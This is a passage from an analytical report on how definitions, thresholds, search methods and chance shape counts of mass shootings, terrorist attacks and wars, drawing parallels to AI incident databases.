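Wigle writes in Perspectives on Terrorism that compilers should put a threshold where different coders will apply it most consistently, even if another would be more useful. This principle favours simple limits. A 24-hour limit has no basis in the psychology of killers, but two coders reading the same police file would probably agree more often on whether the killings fell within 24 hours than on whether they happened at "the same general time".

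These rules work well for killings because each one normally has a body, a location and at least an estimated time of death. An analyst who has those three facts for every victim can regroup the deaths under any of the boundaries above and compare the counts. The START codebook lists the identification numbers of related attacks, so users can rejoin the parts of a coordinated attack. But coders have recorded these links systematically only for attacks after 1997, so users cannot rejoin earlier attacks as reliably.

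News reports may give a single death toll for several terrorist bombings, and the database's coders then have to divide the deaths among the attacks. Until 2017 they divided them equally, which gave some entries a fractional number of deaths. They now use whole numbers and their own judgement, so whether some of these attacks meet a victim threshold may depend on a coder's estimate. Homicide investigators usually know where and roughly when each victim died, but many reports of AI incidents give neither a place nor a time.

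## Sorting events by method, setting and motive

After setting a victim threshold and an event boundary, compilers still have to decide which kinds of killing to include. They usually sort killings by weapon, by whether people died in a public place, and by motive. One category can grow for decades while the total barely changes, because another is shrinking.

### Public, family and felony shootings

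In the Congressional Research Service's *Mass Murder with Firearms*, Krouse and Richardson (2015) identified 317 shootings between 1999 and 2013 with at least four people shot dead. They started from the FBI's homicide data, checked it against press accounts, and added cases that the police had not reported. They then put each shooting into one of three groups:

- Public shootings happen at least partly in a place such as a school, workplace or restaurant, and do not stem from another crime or an everyday quarrel.
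- In family shootings, most of the victims are the killer's relatives, and most of them die in a home or a secluded place.
- Other-felony shootings stem from another crime, such as a robbery or a gang feud, or from a "commonplace circumstance" such as an argument or a romantic triangle.

| Group | Shootings, 1999–2013 | Yearly average | 1999–2003 | 2004–2008 | 2009–2013 | Killed or wounded per shooting |
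|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 66 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| Family | 127 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| Other felony | 124 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| All | 317 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 6.3 |

About four in five of these shootings were not public. The average number of shootings per year rose by 1.6 between the first five years and the last. Family shootings rose by 2.8 a year and public ones by 0.6, while other-felony shootings fell by 1.8. The small rise in public shootings depended on 2012, the year of the Newtown attack. Krouse and Richardson found that without that year, the average number of public shootings for 2009 to 2013 would have been lower than for the five years before.

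Data from the criminologist Grant Duwe extend the record for public shootings alone back to 1970. The yearly average rose from 1.1 in the 1970s to 2.7 in the 1980s and 4.0 in the 1990s. Most of the increase came before 2000, as the average was 4.1 for the 2000s and 4.5 for 2010 to 2013. The last figure is based on only 18 shootings in four years. At a constant rate of four a year, a four-year period would have 16 on average, and chance alone would often produce 12 or 20.

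Within a week, two publications had drawn opposite conclusions from the Congressional Research Service study. *Mass Shootings Becoming More Prevalent, CRS Finds* (Aftergood, 2015) presented the averages for public shootings as if they covered all mass murder with firearms. *Library Of Congress Think-Tank Shatters Myth Of “Mass Shooting Epidemic”* (America's 1st Freedom, 2015), an article in a National Rifle Association magazine, said that public shootings had increased only marginally, but left out the word "public" when it said the number would have been lower without 2012. The study makes a similar slip when it describes an estimated 448 mass murders with guns between 1976 and 1999 as "mass public shootings". That would be 18.7 a year, nearly four times the study's highest average for that category.

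### A rising category in a nearly flat total

A longer series shows the pattern more clearly. Turanovic, Pratt and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Deadly Mass Shootings, 1980-2018*, found 720 shootings with at least four people shot dead within 24 hours. Their yearly counts give these averages:

| Shootings per year | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
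| Family | 5.8 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| Felony | 6.1 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| All | 15.8 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.0 |

From the 1990s to 2010–2018, public shootings rose by 48 percent and family shootings by 65 percent, while felony shootings fell by almost half. The total rose by only 6 percent. The groups do not add up to the total because some shootings are both family and felony shootings and others fit no group.

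The rise in public shootings is also the least certain of these changes. There were 30 such shootings in the 1990s and 40 in the nine years from 2010 to 2018. At a constant rate, about 37 of those 70 would have occurred in the 1990s and 33 in the later period. Chance would produce a difference from those expected numbers at least this large roughly one time in eight, compared with less than one time in 200 for the family and felony changes. Counts for single years are even less reliable. The Rockefeller Institute of Government, which tracks public mass shootings without a minimum number of deaths, counted 16 in 2023 and six in 2024.

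Other researchers have found the same divergence. Duwe counted 845 mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, of which 158 were public, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2021). The total had declined from a peak some 20 years earlier, while public shootings had increased over the last decade. Reason's *Americans Can't Agree About How Often Mass Shootings Occur* quotes a review by Rosanna Smart and Terry Schell of RAND, a research organisation, who concluded that public mass shootings had risen slightly over four decades but found "little evidence" of a rise once domestic and felony killings were included. They added that recent shootings are easier to find than old ones, which could exaggerate any increase.

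Whether to count public shootings separately depends on the purpose of the count. Researchers at the Rockefeller Institute of Government point out that a planned attack on strangers leaves time to intervene, whereas a bar fight that turns into a shooting leaves almost none. They propose using "mass shooting" for every shooting with several victims and then grouping them by context. Turanovic and colleagues object to lists limited to public attacks because such lists leave out many of the women and children who die. In half of the 720 shootings they studied, at least one victim was under 18. Of the shootings that killed a child, 91 percent happened in a home and 2.5 percent in a school.

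### Where one category ends and another begins

Many shootings fit more than one group. Krouse and Richardson classed four killings of family members as public because they took place in a roller rink, a day spa and two houses of worship. Counting them as family killings instead would have lowered the public total from 66 to 62. Krouse and Richardson also reviewed Duwe's older cases and removed some from the public group, including the 1993 killings at a Brown's Chicken restaurant in Illinois, which had started as a robbery. Duwe's averages for public shootings were 1.3 a year in the 1970s, 3.2 in the 1980s and 4.2 in the 1990s, each somewhat higher than theirs.

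Motive is harder to classify than method or setting. For 1999 to 2013, Turanovic and colleagues count 62 public shootings and 134 family ones, close to Krouse and Richardson's 66 and 127. But they count only 83 felony shootings, compared with 124. Part of the gap arises because they count fewer shootings overall, 293 compared with 317. Much of the rest probably comes from how each team defines a felony shooting. Turanovic and colleagues require another crime, such as robbery or drug dealing, while Krouse and Richardson also include arguments and romantic triangles.

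The Congressional Research Service's own category of public shootings appears to have widened between its two studies. The agency classed 21 percent of shootings with four or more deaths as public in its 2015 study and 38 percent (99 of 258) in its 2024 study. The felony share fell from 39 to 17 percent. Joining the two series would make public shootings appear to have more than doubled, from 4.4 to 9.9 a year. Turanovic and colleagues counted only 4.6 a year for 2014 to 2018, the part of the later period that their data cover.

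Two differences in method could explain much of this jump. The 2024 definition excludes shootings that were a means to another end, such as robbery or gang violence, but it does not mention arguments or romantic triangles. A shooting that killed four people after a quarrel at a party would have counted as an other-felony shooting in 2015 and might count as a public one in 2024. The later study also dropped any detail about a shooting that its researchers could not confirm. Shootings without a confirmed motive may therefore have ended up in the public group, whereas Krouse and Richardson put 27 unsolved cases in the felony group. The 2024 definition also excludes terrorism, which would make the public group smaller, since the 2015 study counted the 2009 attack at Fort Hood, Texas, as public.

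### Counting only shootings

Sorting by weapon seems simpler, because investigators can usually tell how someone died, but a list of shootings leaves out killings with knives, fire, vehicles and bombs. A 2015 Congressional Research Service study cites USA Today figures for 2006 to 2013, when the United States had about 30.3 mass murders a year with four or more deaths. Killers used only guns in 21.5 of them, guns and something else in 1.25, and no gun in about 7.5, so a list of shootings would miss about a quarter of these mass murders.

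Counts limited to shootings leave out some well-known attacks. Sandel and Martaindale describe an attack in October 2017 in which a man drove a truck along a New York path for cyclists and walkers, killing eight people and injuring 11. In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people, enough to meet Congress's threshold for a mass killing, and injured hundreds. The largest gap is in 2001, for which Turanovic and colleagues list 11 mass shootings, the second-lowest total in their 39 years of data. Nearly 3,000 people died in the September 11 attacks that year.

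With a firearms-only series, researchers also cannot tell a fall in killing from a change of weapon. Suppose a country has 30 mass killings a year, 22 of them with guns. The count of shootings would fall to 17 whether five of the gunmen killed with vehicles instead or never attacked. Only a list that covers every weapon, such as the AP, USA Today and Northeastern database, would show that the total stayed at 30 in the first case and fell to 25 in the second.

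Some evidence suggests that killers in the United States did not switch away from guns on a large scale. Duwe found that they used firearms in 69 percent of mass murders between 1976 and 1999. In USA Today's data for 2006 to 2013, the share was about 75 percent, including attacks that also involved other weapons. The two sources may cover different kinds of cases, so the small increase means little, but a large shift to other weapons would probably be visible in the data.

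Some attacks don't fit a single category because the killer used more than one weapon. If a man shoots three people dead and stabs a fourth to death, a list of mass killings with a threshold of four deaths includes the attack. Turanovic and colleagues would leave it out because they require four people with fatal gunshot wounds.

### Active shooters

The FBI and its partners designed the active-shooter series to study attacks that are still under way when police can respond, but readers have used it for other purposes. The series has no minimum number of victims, so an attack can qualify even if every shot misses. Sandel and Martaindale cite the FBI's inclusion of a 2006 case in which a student at Memorial Middle School in Joplin, Missouri, fired once and hit nobody before his gun jammed.

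The series also leaves out many shootings with high death tolls. The FBI excludes gang and drug violence, domestic disputes, and shootings that police learn about only after they have ended. The series therefore doesn't count a man who kills his wife and three children at home, but it can count a student who shoots at people in a school without hitting anyone.

As a result, the FBI series overlaps only partly with lists of mass killings. Of its 333 active-shooter incidents from 2000 to 2019, 135, or 41 percent, met Congress's threshold of three deaths for a mass killing. Turanovic and colleagues report that the series rose from three incidents in 2000 to 30 in 2018, while their own count of shootings with at least four people shot dead rose from 17 to 19. They also report that only seven of the FBI's 30 incidents met that four-death threshold, so using the FBI figure as the number of mass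 shootings in 2018 would include 23 incidents that fell short and miss 12 that qualified.

The FBI's first report on the series, in 2014, warned that it was "not a study of mass killings or mass shootings". Journalists nevertheless began to use the terms as synonyms, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government, and specialists sometimes do the same. *Advancing Mass Shooting Research To Inform Practice*, by Lopez, Crimmins and Haskins, reviewed 44 studies for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, and criticised their inconsistent definitions. It also states that mass shootings have become more frequent in recent years, but cites four reports on active shooters as evidence.

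### The American share of the world's mass shootings

The choice of category can greatly affect comparisons between countries, as a dispute between two American researchers, Adam Lankford and John Lott, shows. As Booty and colleagues recount, Lankford studied mass shootings with four or more deaths from 1966 to 2012 and put the US share of the world total at 31 percent. Lott replied that Lankford had severely undercounted attacks in other countries and, using the Global Terrorism Database, put the US share below 1.43 percent.

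Lankford's share implies about 2.2 cases in the rest of the world for every American case, while Lott's implies at least 69. The two could have counted the same attacks in the United States and still reached these results.

Much of the disagreement between Lott and Lankford was about whether terrorism belongs in the category. Lott included terrorist attacks, which armed groups often carry out in some countries. When the Washington Post removed these cases, Lott's results came closer to Lankford's. Booty and colleagues attribute only some of the gap to terrorism, so Lott's charge that Lankford had missed foreign attacks may still be partly right.

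Both rules are defensible, but they suit different questions. Researchers studying how often people with no armed group behind them attack strangers in public have good reason to leave out attacks by insurgents. Those comparing the danger of dying in a mass shooting across countries should include them, because insurgent attacks add to that danger. Readers therefore cannot conclude from Lankford's figure that Americans face an unusually high risk from mass shootings of every kind, or from Lott's that attacks like the one in Newtown are rare in the United States by world standards.

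*Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) gives a more recent estimate that is closer to Lankford's, putting the US share of public mass shootings at 16 to 26 percent. The US has about 4 percent of the world's people, so even the lower figure is four times its share of the population.

### When coders' judgement drifts

The meaning of categories such as "public" and "indiscriminate" can also change without anyone rewriting their definitions. Researchers at the Rockefeller Institute of Government describe such a change in the everyday use of "mass shooting". After the 1999 attack at Columbine High School in Colorado, people mostly used the phrase for planned attacks that resembled Columbine. Over time they applied it more loosely to any shooting with several victims, including fights outside nightclubs and killings within families.

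A psychology experiment suggests one way such drift might happen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the researchers gradually reduced the share of blue dots from 50 to 6 percent. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not to be. The researchers found the same effect when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Warning participants about the effect, or paying them to stay consistent, did not remove it.

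If database editors behaved the same way, a real decline in clear cases would lead them to accept more doubtful ones, and the count would fall by less than the violence. But the experiment is only a rough guide to their work, because its participants judged hundreds of items in quick succession, without a written definition or colleagues to consult. Editors can reread the rule and look up earlier decisions. They have little room to stretch a requirement such as four deaths, but more when deciding whether an attack was indiscriminate or whether an AI system caused a harm. The experiment also doesn't explain the looser use of "mass shooting" since Columbine, because public mass shootings did not become rarer in those years.

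Some databases are more exposed to this kind of drift than others. Turanovic and colleagues had ten coders classify the same five shootings, and their agreement was 0.995 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Five cases out of 720 is a very small test, and agreement at one time does not show that the coders would make the same decisions ten years later. Having one team code all 39 years in a single project, with two other members reviewing each case, is a better safeguard. Unless the coders worked through the shootings in date order, a gradual change in their judgement would not have produced a false trend. The Gun Violence Archive lacks this safeguard because it adds shootings as they happen.

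## How events are found, and why recent years look fuller

### From a killing to a record

The Gun Violence Archive adds shootings as they happen, so its staff can look for each one while the news is fresh. According to Smart and Schell's (2021) RAND essay on mass shootings, the archive uses automated queries and manual research to search more than 7,500 police, media and government sources, then checks each case again and removes duplicates. The disadvantage of working quickly is that early reports sometimes give the wrong number of victims.

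Researchers who reconstruct past decades can use later and more accurate reports, but they have to find the events first. Turanovic and colleagues compiled a preliminary list of shootings from 21 existing databases and reports, including the FBI's homicide file. They then searched news archives covering more than 15,000 sources, and ran extra searches for states that seldom report to the FBI. They kept a shooting on the list only if they found at least two further sources for it. Where accounts conflicted, they preferred court records, then police records, then the most recent news articles. Hundreds of the 720 shootings they found appear in no other public database.

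The choice of search terms can create an apparent trend. Newspapers did not regularly use the phrase "mass shooting" until recently, so a search for that phrase alone would find far more cases from recent years than from earlier ones. The team therefore also searched for terms such as "quadruple homicide", "massacre" and "slain".

Some records change after compilers enter them. Turanovic and colleagues count victims who die of their wounds weeks or months later, so a shooting first reported with three deaths can still reach the threshold of four.

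### Gaps and errors in the FBI's homicide file

Researchers reconstructing past mass killings in the United States usually start with the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Report. It covers homicides since 1976, and Smart and Schell estimate that it is about 90 percent complete. The missing homicides are not a random sample, because some states report nothing for a year or part of a year, and their mass killings drop out of the file until reporting resumes.

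The file also contains killings that did not happen as recorded. Sometimes a police agency lists a victim twice, two agencies report the same homicide, or an offender appears as a victim. According to the criminologists Fox and Levin, many police departments enter everyone killed or injured in an attack as a homicide victim, a mistake that matters especially for mass killings. The false death toll in Jonesboro came from this mistake.

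Such mistakes are relatively uncommon in the file as a whole, according to Smart and Schell, but even a low error rate can distort the count of a rare event. The Gun Violence Archive's data for 2014 to 2023 contain 258 shootings with at least four deaths and 4,327 others with at least four people shot. Suppose half of the 4,327 involved at least one death, and police listed all the wounded as dead in 2 percent of those fatal shootings. The file would then contain about 43 false mass killings, one for every six real ones.

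Researchers can use news reports to correct many of these errors, and the FBI file to find killings that a news search would miss. Grant Duwe, the criminologist whose data series on public shootings appeared above, uses the file to learn when and where most mass killings took place, then looks for detailed news reports on each.

### Why older events go missing

Recency bias is the tendency of a database to contain a larger share of recent events than of old ones. Smart and Schell argue that it is worst for lists with a low threshold. A recent shooting with few deaths is fairly easy to find online, while a similar one from 1985 may survive only in a local newspaper that nobody has digitised. A threshold of four deaths reduces the bias, without removing it, by limiting the list to killings that got more coverage and also appear in official death data.

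Suppose 100 shootings happen every year, of which 20 kill at least four people. For 1985, researchers find half of those 20 and a fifth of the other 80, which gives 26 records. For 2025, they find 90 percent of the deadlier shootings and 80 percent of the rest, which gives 82. The full list more than triples even though the violence has not changed. A list of only the shootings with at least four deaths grows less, but it still rises from 10 to 18.

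In *The Truth About Mass Public Shootings* (Reason, 2014), Duwe measured the bias in the Mother Jones list by comparing it with a fuller set of public shootings with four or more deaths. Mother Jones had 67 cases for 1982 to 2013, and Duwe had 114. The averages in the table are the totals for each period divided by its number of years.

| Period | Mother Jones | Duwe | Mother Jones as a share of Duwe | Mother Jones, per year | Duwe, per year |
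|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1989 | 8 | 25 | 32% | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 1990–1999 | 23 | 42 | 55% | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 2000–2009 | 20 | 29 | 69% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2010–2013 | 16 | 18 | 89% | 4.0 | 4.5 |

From the first period to the last, the yearly average quadruples on the Mother Jones list and rises by 44 percent on Duwe's. Most of the increase on the magazine's list therefore seems to come from cases missing from the 1980s. Four of the magazine's cases are not in Duwe's data because he judged that they took place mostly in homes. Without them, the last two shares fall to 62 and 78 percent, but the pattern remains.

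Duwe could not be certain why the list had these gaps, because Mother Jones had published little about how it searched. The most likely reason is that it relied only on news reports, which are harder to find for older cases. The magazine used a threshold of four deaths for almost all of this period, so the comparison also supports Smart and Schell's point that a high threshold is not enough.

Recent shootings can also be undercounted. Smart and Schell note that daily local newspapers have closed across much of the United States, which could make some recent shootings harder to find. Shootings that coincide with a presidential election may get less coverage and be missing from lists based on news. The updated version of the essay (RAND, 2026) still stresses how much estimates of the trend depend on the definition.

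### How the starting year shapes a trend

Even a complete list can give a misleading trend if it starts at an unusual time. Duwe calculated that the yearly rate of public mass shootings per 100 million Americans averaged 1.50 from 1982 to 1995, 1.00 from 1996 to 2006, and 1.51 from 2007 to 2013. A chart that began in 1996 would show a rise of about 50%, while one that began in 1982 would show a dip and a recovery. Duwe concluded that researchers should try to explain the low rate around 2000 instead of the later rise.

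The FBI's active-shooter series begins in 2000, in the middle of that dip. The bureau's first report counted one incident in 2000 and 17 in 2013, and put the average increase at 16 percent a year. Smart and Schell cite John Lott's criticism that starting in 2000, a year with unusually few shootings, produced much of the increase.

Some of the police officials Lopez and colleagues consulted recommended using data only from 2000 on, because information from before the internet is hard to get. That would avoid the poorest records, but every trend would then start from a low point. Researchers who want to begin in 2000 could at least check whether their result holds with a different first year.

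The result changes again with a later end date. Duwe's data up to 2018 show a recent rise in public mass shootings, even after allowing for population growth. *Patterns and prevalence of lethal mass violence* (Duwe, 2020) also found that the attacks had become more severe.

### Mass murder since 1900

According to *A Circle of Distortion* (2005), commentators had claimed for some twenty years that an unprecedented wave of mass murder began in the mid-1960s. Hardly anyone had studied the decades before. For *Patterns and Prevalence of Mass Murder in Twentieth-Century America*, Duwe (2004) used the New York Times and the FBI's homicide file to find 909 mass killings from 1900 to 1999. In each case, four or more people were killed within 24 hours, by any weapon.

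Duwe confirmed that a wave began in the mid-1960s but found that mass murder had also been fairly common in the 1920s and 1930s. Duwe's book *Mass Murder in the United States* divides the century into 1900 to 1939, 1940 to 1965, and 1966 to 1999. Gun Culture 2.0's *Mass Murder in the United States, 1900-1999* (2017), a blog post on the book, describes the middle period as a trough between two waves. The average death toll hardly changed, from 5.96 deaths per killing in the first decade of the century to 5.46 in the last.

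Several modern lists begin just as this trough ends. The Violence Project (2019), a research group, starts its database of mass shooters with the 1966 shooting from a tower at the University of Texas, on the grounds that later shootings received enough news coverage to study. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's list also starts in 1966. The choice makes sense given the sources, but readers cannot tell from these lists whether the rise that follows is new or a return to an earlier level.

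Duwe's century of data doesn't fully answer that question for public shootings, because the earlier peak includes killings of whole families, which were more common before the 1970s than later. Duwe suggests that a real increase in public killings, together with sensational coverage, may explain why scholars thought mass murder as a whole had reached a record level.

The evidence for the early decades is also thinner. The FBI file begins in 1976, so from 1900 to 1975 the series depends on what the New York Times printed, and the newspaper probably missed some killings in distant towns. If so, the peak of the 1920s and 1930s was higher than recorded. The same gaps could make the trough look deeper than it was. However, the rate of mass murder broadly follows the overall homicide rate, which suggests that the trough was at least partly real.

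### The Global Terrorism Database

Several institutions have collected data for the Global Terrorism Database, using different methods. Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, part of a private security company, recorded the attacks of 1970 to 1997 on index cards, which researchers at START later coded electronically. The cards for 1993 went missing before Pinkerton handed over the collection. START recovered each country's total attacks, deaths and injuries for that year from an old Pinkerton report. Researchers can use these totals to fill the gap in a yearly chart, but they cannot apply a different victim threshold or event boundary to 1993 without records of the individual attacks.

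The database team has tried several times to rebuild the year. Good Authority's *Global Terrorism Data Show That the Reach of Terrorism Is Expanding* reports that the latest attempt recovered about 15 percent of the original cases. More money would probably raise that figure, but the team is confident it could never recover close to the full set. This is a rare direct measure of how much a later search misses. The 15 percent recovered is lower than the 32 percent for Mother Jones in the 1980s, perhaps because terrorist attacks happen all over the world and many do little damage.

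Acosta and Ramos (2017), in *Introducing the 1993 Terrorism and Political Violence Dataset*, offered a separate collection for the missing year. They argued that the gap kept researchers from reliably studying change over the database's full range. But adding their data to the series brings in another collecting team, whose search may have been wider or narrower than Pinkerton's.

START says that some news sources disappeared before researchers could use them, which made attacks between 1998 and 2007 harder to find, so the counts for those years are probably too low. START's *History of the GTD* says that when the ongoing collection moved to the University of Maryland in spring 2012, it gained a much larger and more varied set of news sources, a new data management system, and software that picks out articles about terrorist attacks, much as AIM does for AI incidents. These changes would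 tend to raise the count even if the number of attacks stayed constant. The lost sources in the earlier years and the wider search in the later ones therefore both push the line upwards on a chart that runs from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s.

START tells users to consider breaks in data collection when they compare levels of attacks and casualties before and after them. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* lists 1998, 2008 and 2012 as years when changes in the figures may partly reflect changes in collection. Changes in collection could account for a tenth of the later rise or most of it. Researchers would need to apply the old and new methods to the same months to measure the share.

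The series now stops in 2020, because START lost its funding after collecting only part of the data for 2021.

### Backfilling and the incomplete latest year

Backfilling means adding records for past years after those years have ended. In June 2025 the Rockefeller Institute of Government announced that it had used a new search method to find 25 more mass public shootings from 1966 to 2022, which raised its total for those years from 441 to 466. Deaths rose by only 19, from 1,569 to 1,588, or less than one per added shooting, compared with an average of 3.6 for the existing cases. The number of injured rose by 142, almost six per added shooting, so the overlooked attacks mostly injured people rather than killing them. The institute seems to have corrected older entries as well, since the share of school shootings fell by more than the additions can explain, and those corrections may account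 for some of the change in deaths. Even so, the pattern fits Smart and Schell's argument that the shootings missing from the data are those with few deaths.

Adding a few records can change a trend a lot if they fall in its first year. The FBI's first report listed one active-shooter incident for 2000, but the FBI later raised the figure to three. There were 17 incidents in 2013, so the revision reduces the increase since 2000 from seventeenfold to less than sixfold. The FBI also raised its figure for 2018 from 27 to 30.

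The count for the latest year is usually too low because some records arrive later. The invented table below shows one year's events as compilers learn about them.

| When someone reads the database | Four or more deaths | Fewer than four deaths | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year later | 19 | 41 | 60 |
| Two years later | 20 | 52 | 72 |
| Five years later | 20 | 60 | 80 |

If every year had the same events and the same delays, someone who opened the database today would see 80 records for the year that ended five years ago and 60 for the one that ended a year ago, an apparent fall of 25 percent. For events with four or more deaths, the apparent fall would be only 5 percent. Recency bias makes distant decades look less violent than they were, and late records do the same to the last year or two, so a steady level of violence can appear as a long rise followed by a sudden drop.

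Figures for part of a year are even harder to interpret. By June 6, 2025, the Rockefeller Institute of Government had recorded five mass public shootings that year. At that pace the year would have ended with about 12, but the institute's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026) counts 20. Those 20 shootings killed 36 people, or 1.8 per shooting, compared with 3.7 for the 27 shootings from January 2023 to early June 2025. Shootings may have become more frequent in the second half of the year. A more thorough search for attacks with few deaths would have produced the same pattern, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

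One remedy for late records is to compare the years' counts after the same amount of time. In the invented example, both years had 60 records after their first twelve months, so the false decline disappears. This comparison requires old versions of the database, because a live list shows all 80 records for the earlier year. It also assumes that compilers search no faster or more widely than before.

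## Separating a change of definition from a change in the world

### How much chance can explain

Besides new rules, chance can raise or lower any count, even a complete one that compilers made under a single rule.

Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. A country that averages four mass killings a year will have six or more in about one year in five and two or fewer in about one year in four, even if the underlying rate never changes.

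To compare two periods of equal length, an analyst can take the square root of each total. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4, whatever the average, so one test works for small and large totals alike. Baguley, in *A quick method for performing power analyses on Poisson counts*, recommends this shortcut for rough work and simulation for anything more elaborate. If the totals are A and B, the test statistic is

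z = √2 × (√B − √A)

When nothing has changed, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time, so a difference is usually called statistically significant when z is outside that range. Duwe's list has 42 public mass shootings for the 1990s and 29 for the 2000s, a fall of 31 percent. This fall is not statistically significant, because z is −1.55 and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12 percent of the time.

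Such a result does not show that the rate stayed the same, because the test may have had little chance of detecting a real change. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a formula for how much data an analyst needs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from a yearly rate of λ₁ to λ₂ at the 5 percent level:

years needed in each period = 4 / (√λ₂ − √λ₁)²

The 4 in the numerator comes from the variance of 1/4. Over *n* years, the average of the square-rooted yearly counts has a variance of 1/(4*n*), so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 1/(2*n*). For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance. Solving for *n* gives a numerator of 2.8²/2, or about 4.

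For a rise from four events a year to six, the formula gives 4 / (2.449 − 2)², or about 20 years of data before the change and 20 years after it.

| Change in yearly rate | Size of change | Years needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 25% | 72 |
| 4 to 6 | 50% | 20 |
| 4 to 7 | 75% | 10 |
| 4 to 8 | 100% | 6 |
| 40 to 60 | 50% | 2 |

With ten years of data on each side, an analyst would detect the rise from four to six a year only about half the time, and with five years about 30 percent of the time. These rough figures assume that the killings are independent. If one attack inspires others, yearly counts vary more than the Poisson distribution implies, and the analyst needs more years of data.

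### When a new rule outweighs a real change

Suppose a list of mass killings requires at least four deaths and records four events a year. Another three killings a year have exactly three deaths, so the list leaves them out. If the compilers lower the threshold to three, the count goes from four a year to seven. An analyst who didn't know about the change would need less than ten years of data on each side of it for an 80 percent chance of finding a significant "rise". That is half the time needed to detect a real rise from four to six.

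Collecting more years of data would make the false rise more statistically significant without correcting the mistake, because the test can only rule out chance and can't distinguish a change in the violence from a change in the definition.

The new threshold could also hide an improvement. If both kinds of killing fell by 40 percent in the year of the change, the count would still rise from 4 to 4.2.

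### Why death totals are less stable than event counts

Adding up deaths instead of events reduces the effect of including a few more shootings with three deaths each, but a single attack can dominate a year's total. In 2017 the Gun Violence Archive recorded 24 shootings with at least four people killed, in which 191 people died. Without the Las Vegas concert shooting, there would have been 4 percent fewer events and about 30 percent fewer deaths.

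Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Wars are a well-studied example. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, using the Correlates of War data set. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the Second World War had 16.6 million.

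Clauset found that wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to the power −1.53. Under this law, wars above a given death toll are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll. With this exponent, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average of any real list jumps whenever a war deadlier than all the others is added, and a long run of small wars is little help in predicting the size of the next one. In Clauset's comparison, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

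### How long a peace must last to rule out luck

No war since 1945 has had nearly as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Scholars disagree about whether the world has become more peaceful or has only been lucky. Clauset's 2018 analysis tests the second possibility.

Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter of 95 wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated thousands of alternative histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, so the simulations had no built-in trend toward peace. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars.

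Luck looks less likely under a simpler calculation. If large wars had begun at a constant rate, there would be about a one in ten chance that five or fewer of the 24 began in the last 64 years. Clauset's figure is higher because it includes quiet stretches at any point in the record. That seems the fairer test, since scholars chose 1945 as a turning point knowing how quiet the following decades had been.

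Clauset also extended the simulations beyond 2003, assuming that large wars would keep starting once every 12.8 years. That rate would have to last about 100 more years before the real record differed significantly from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In an interview with the magazine Nautilus, Clauset gave the range as 100 to 140 years and said that a model with details such as where wars happened and who fought them might shorten the wait.

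Clauset acknowledges that a test on 95 wars has little statistical power, and concludes that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. But the recorded rate of large wars fell by half, and if the underlying rate fell that much too, the change matters a great deal even though the test cannot confirm it.

Researchers who think war has declined responded partly by changing what they counted. *On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) divided battle deaths by world population, added civil wars, and tried 1950 as the turning point as well as 1945. The later date puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War before the turning point. With all three revisions, the paper could reject the hypothesis of no change for a wide range of war sizes. It reports that the result depends on adjusting for population.

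Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by population because population has grown so much that the result nearly always appears to decline. Clauset adds that this adjustment implies doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Spagat and van Weezel reply that deaths per person measure the risk that someone picked at random will die in a war. They accept that this risk may have fallen while the process that produces wars of a given absolute size stayed the same, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Analysts of AI incidents must similarly decide whether to divide incident counts by the amount of use.

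*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) covers only the 95 wars between states but models the full range of battle deaths instead of only the largest wars. It finds evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

A data set's inclusion rule can leave out the wars of whole regions. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that, for the years before 1920, Correlates of War in effect includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. They used another data set, Project Mars, which has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and includes those with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not the participants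 were states.

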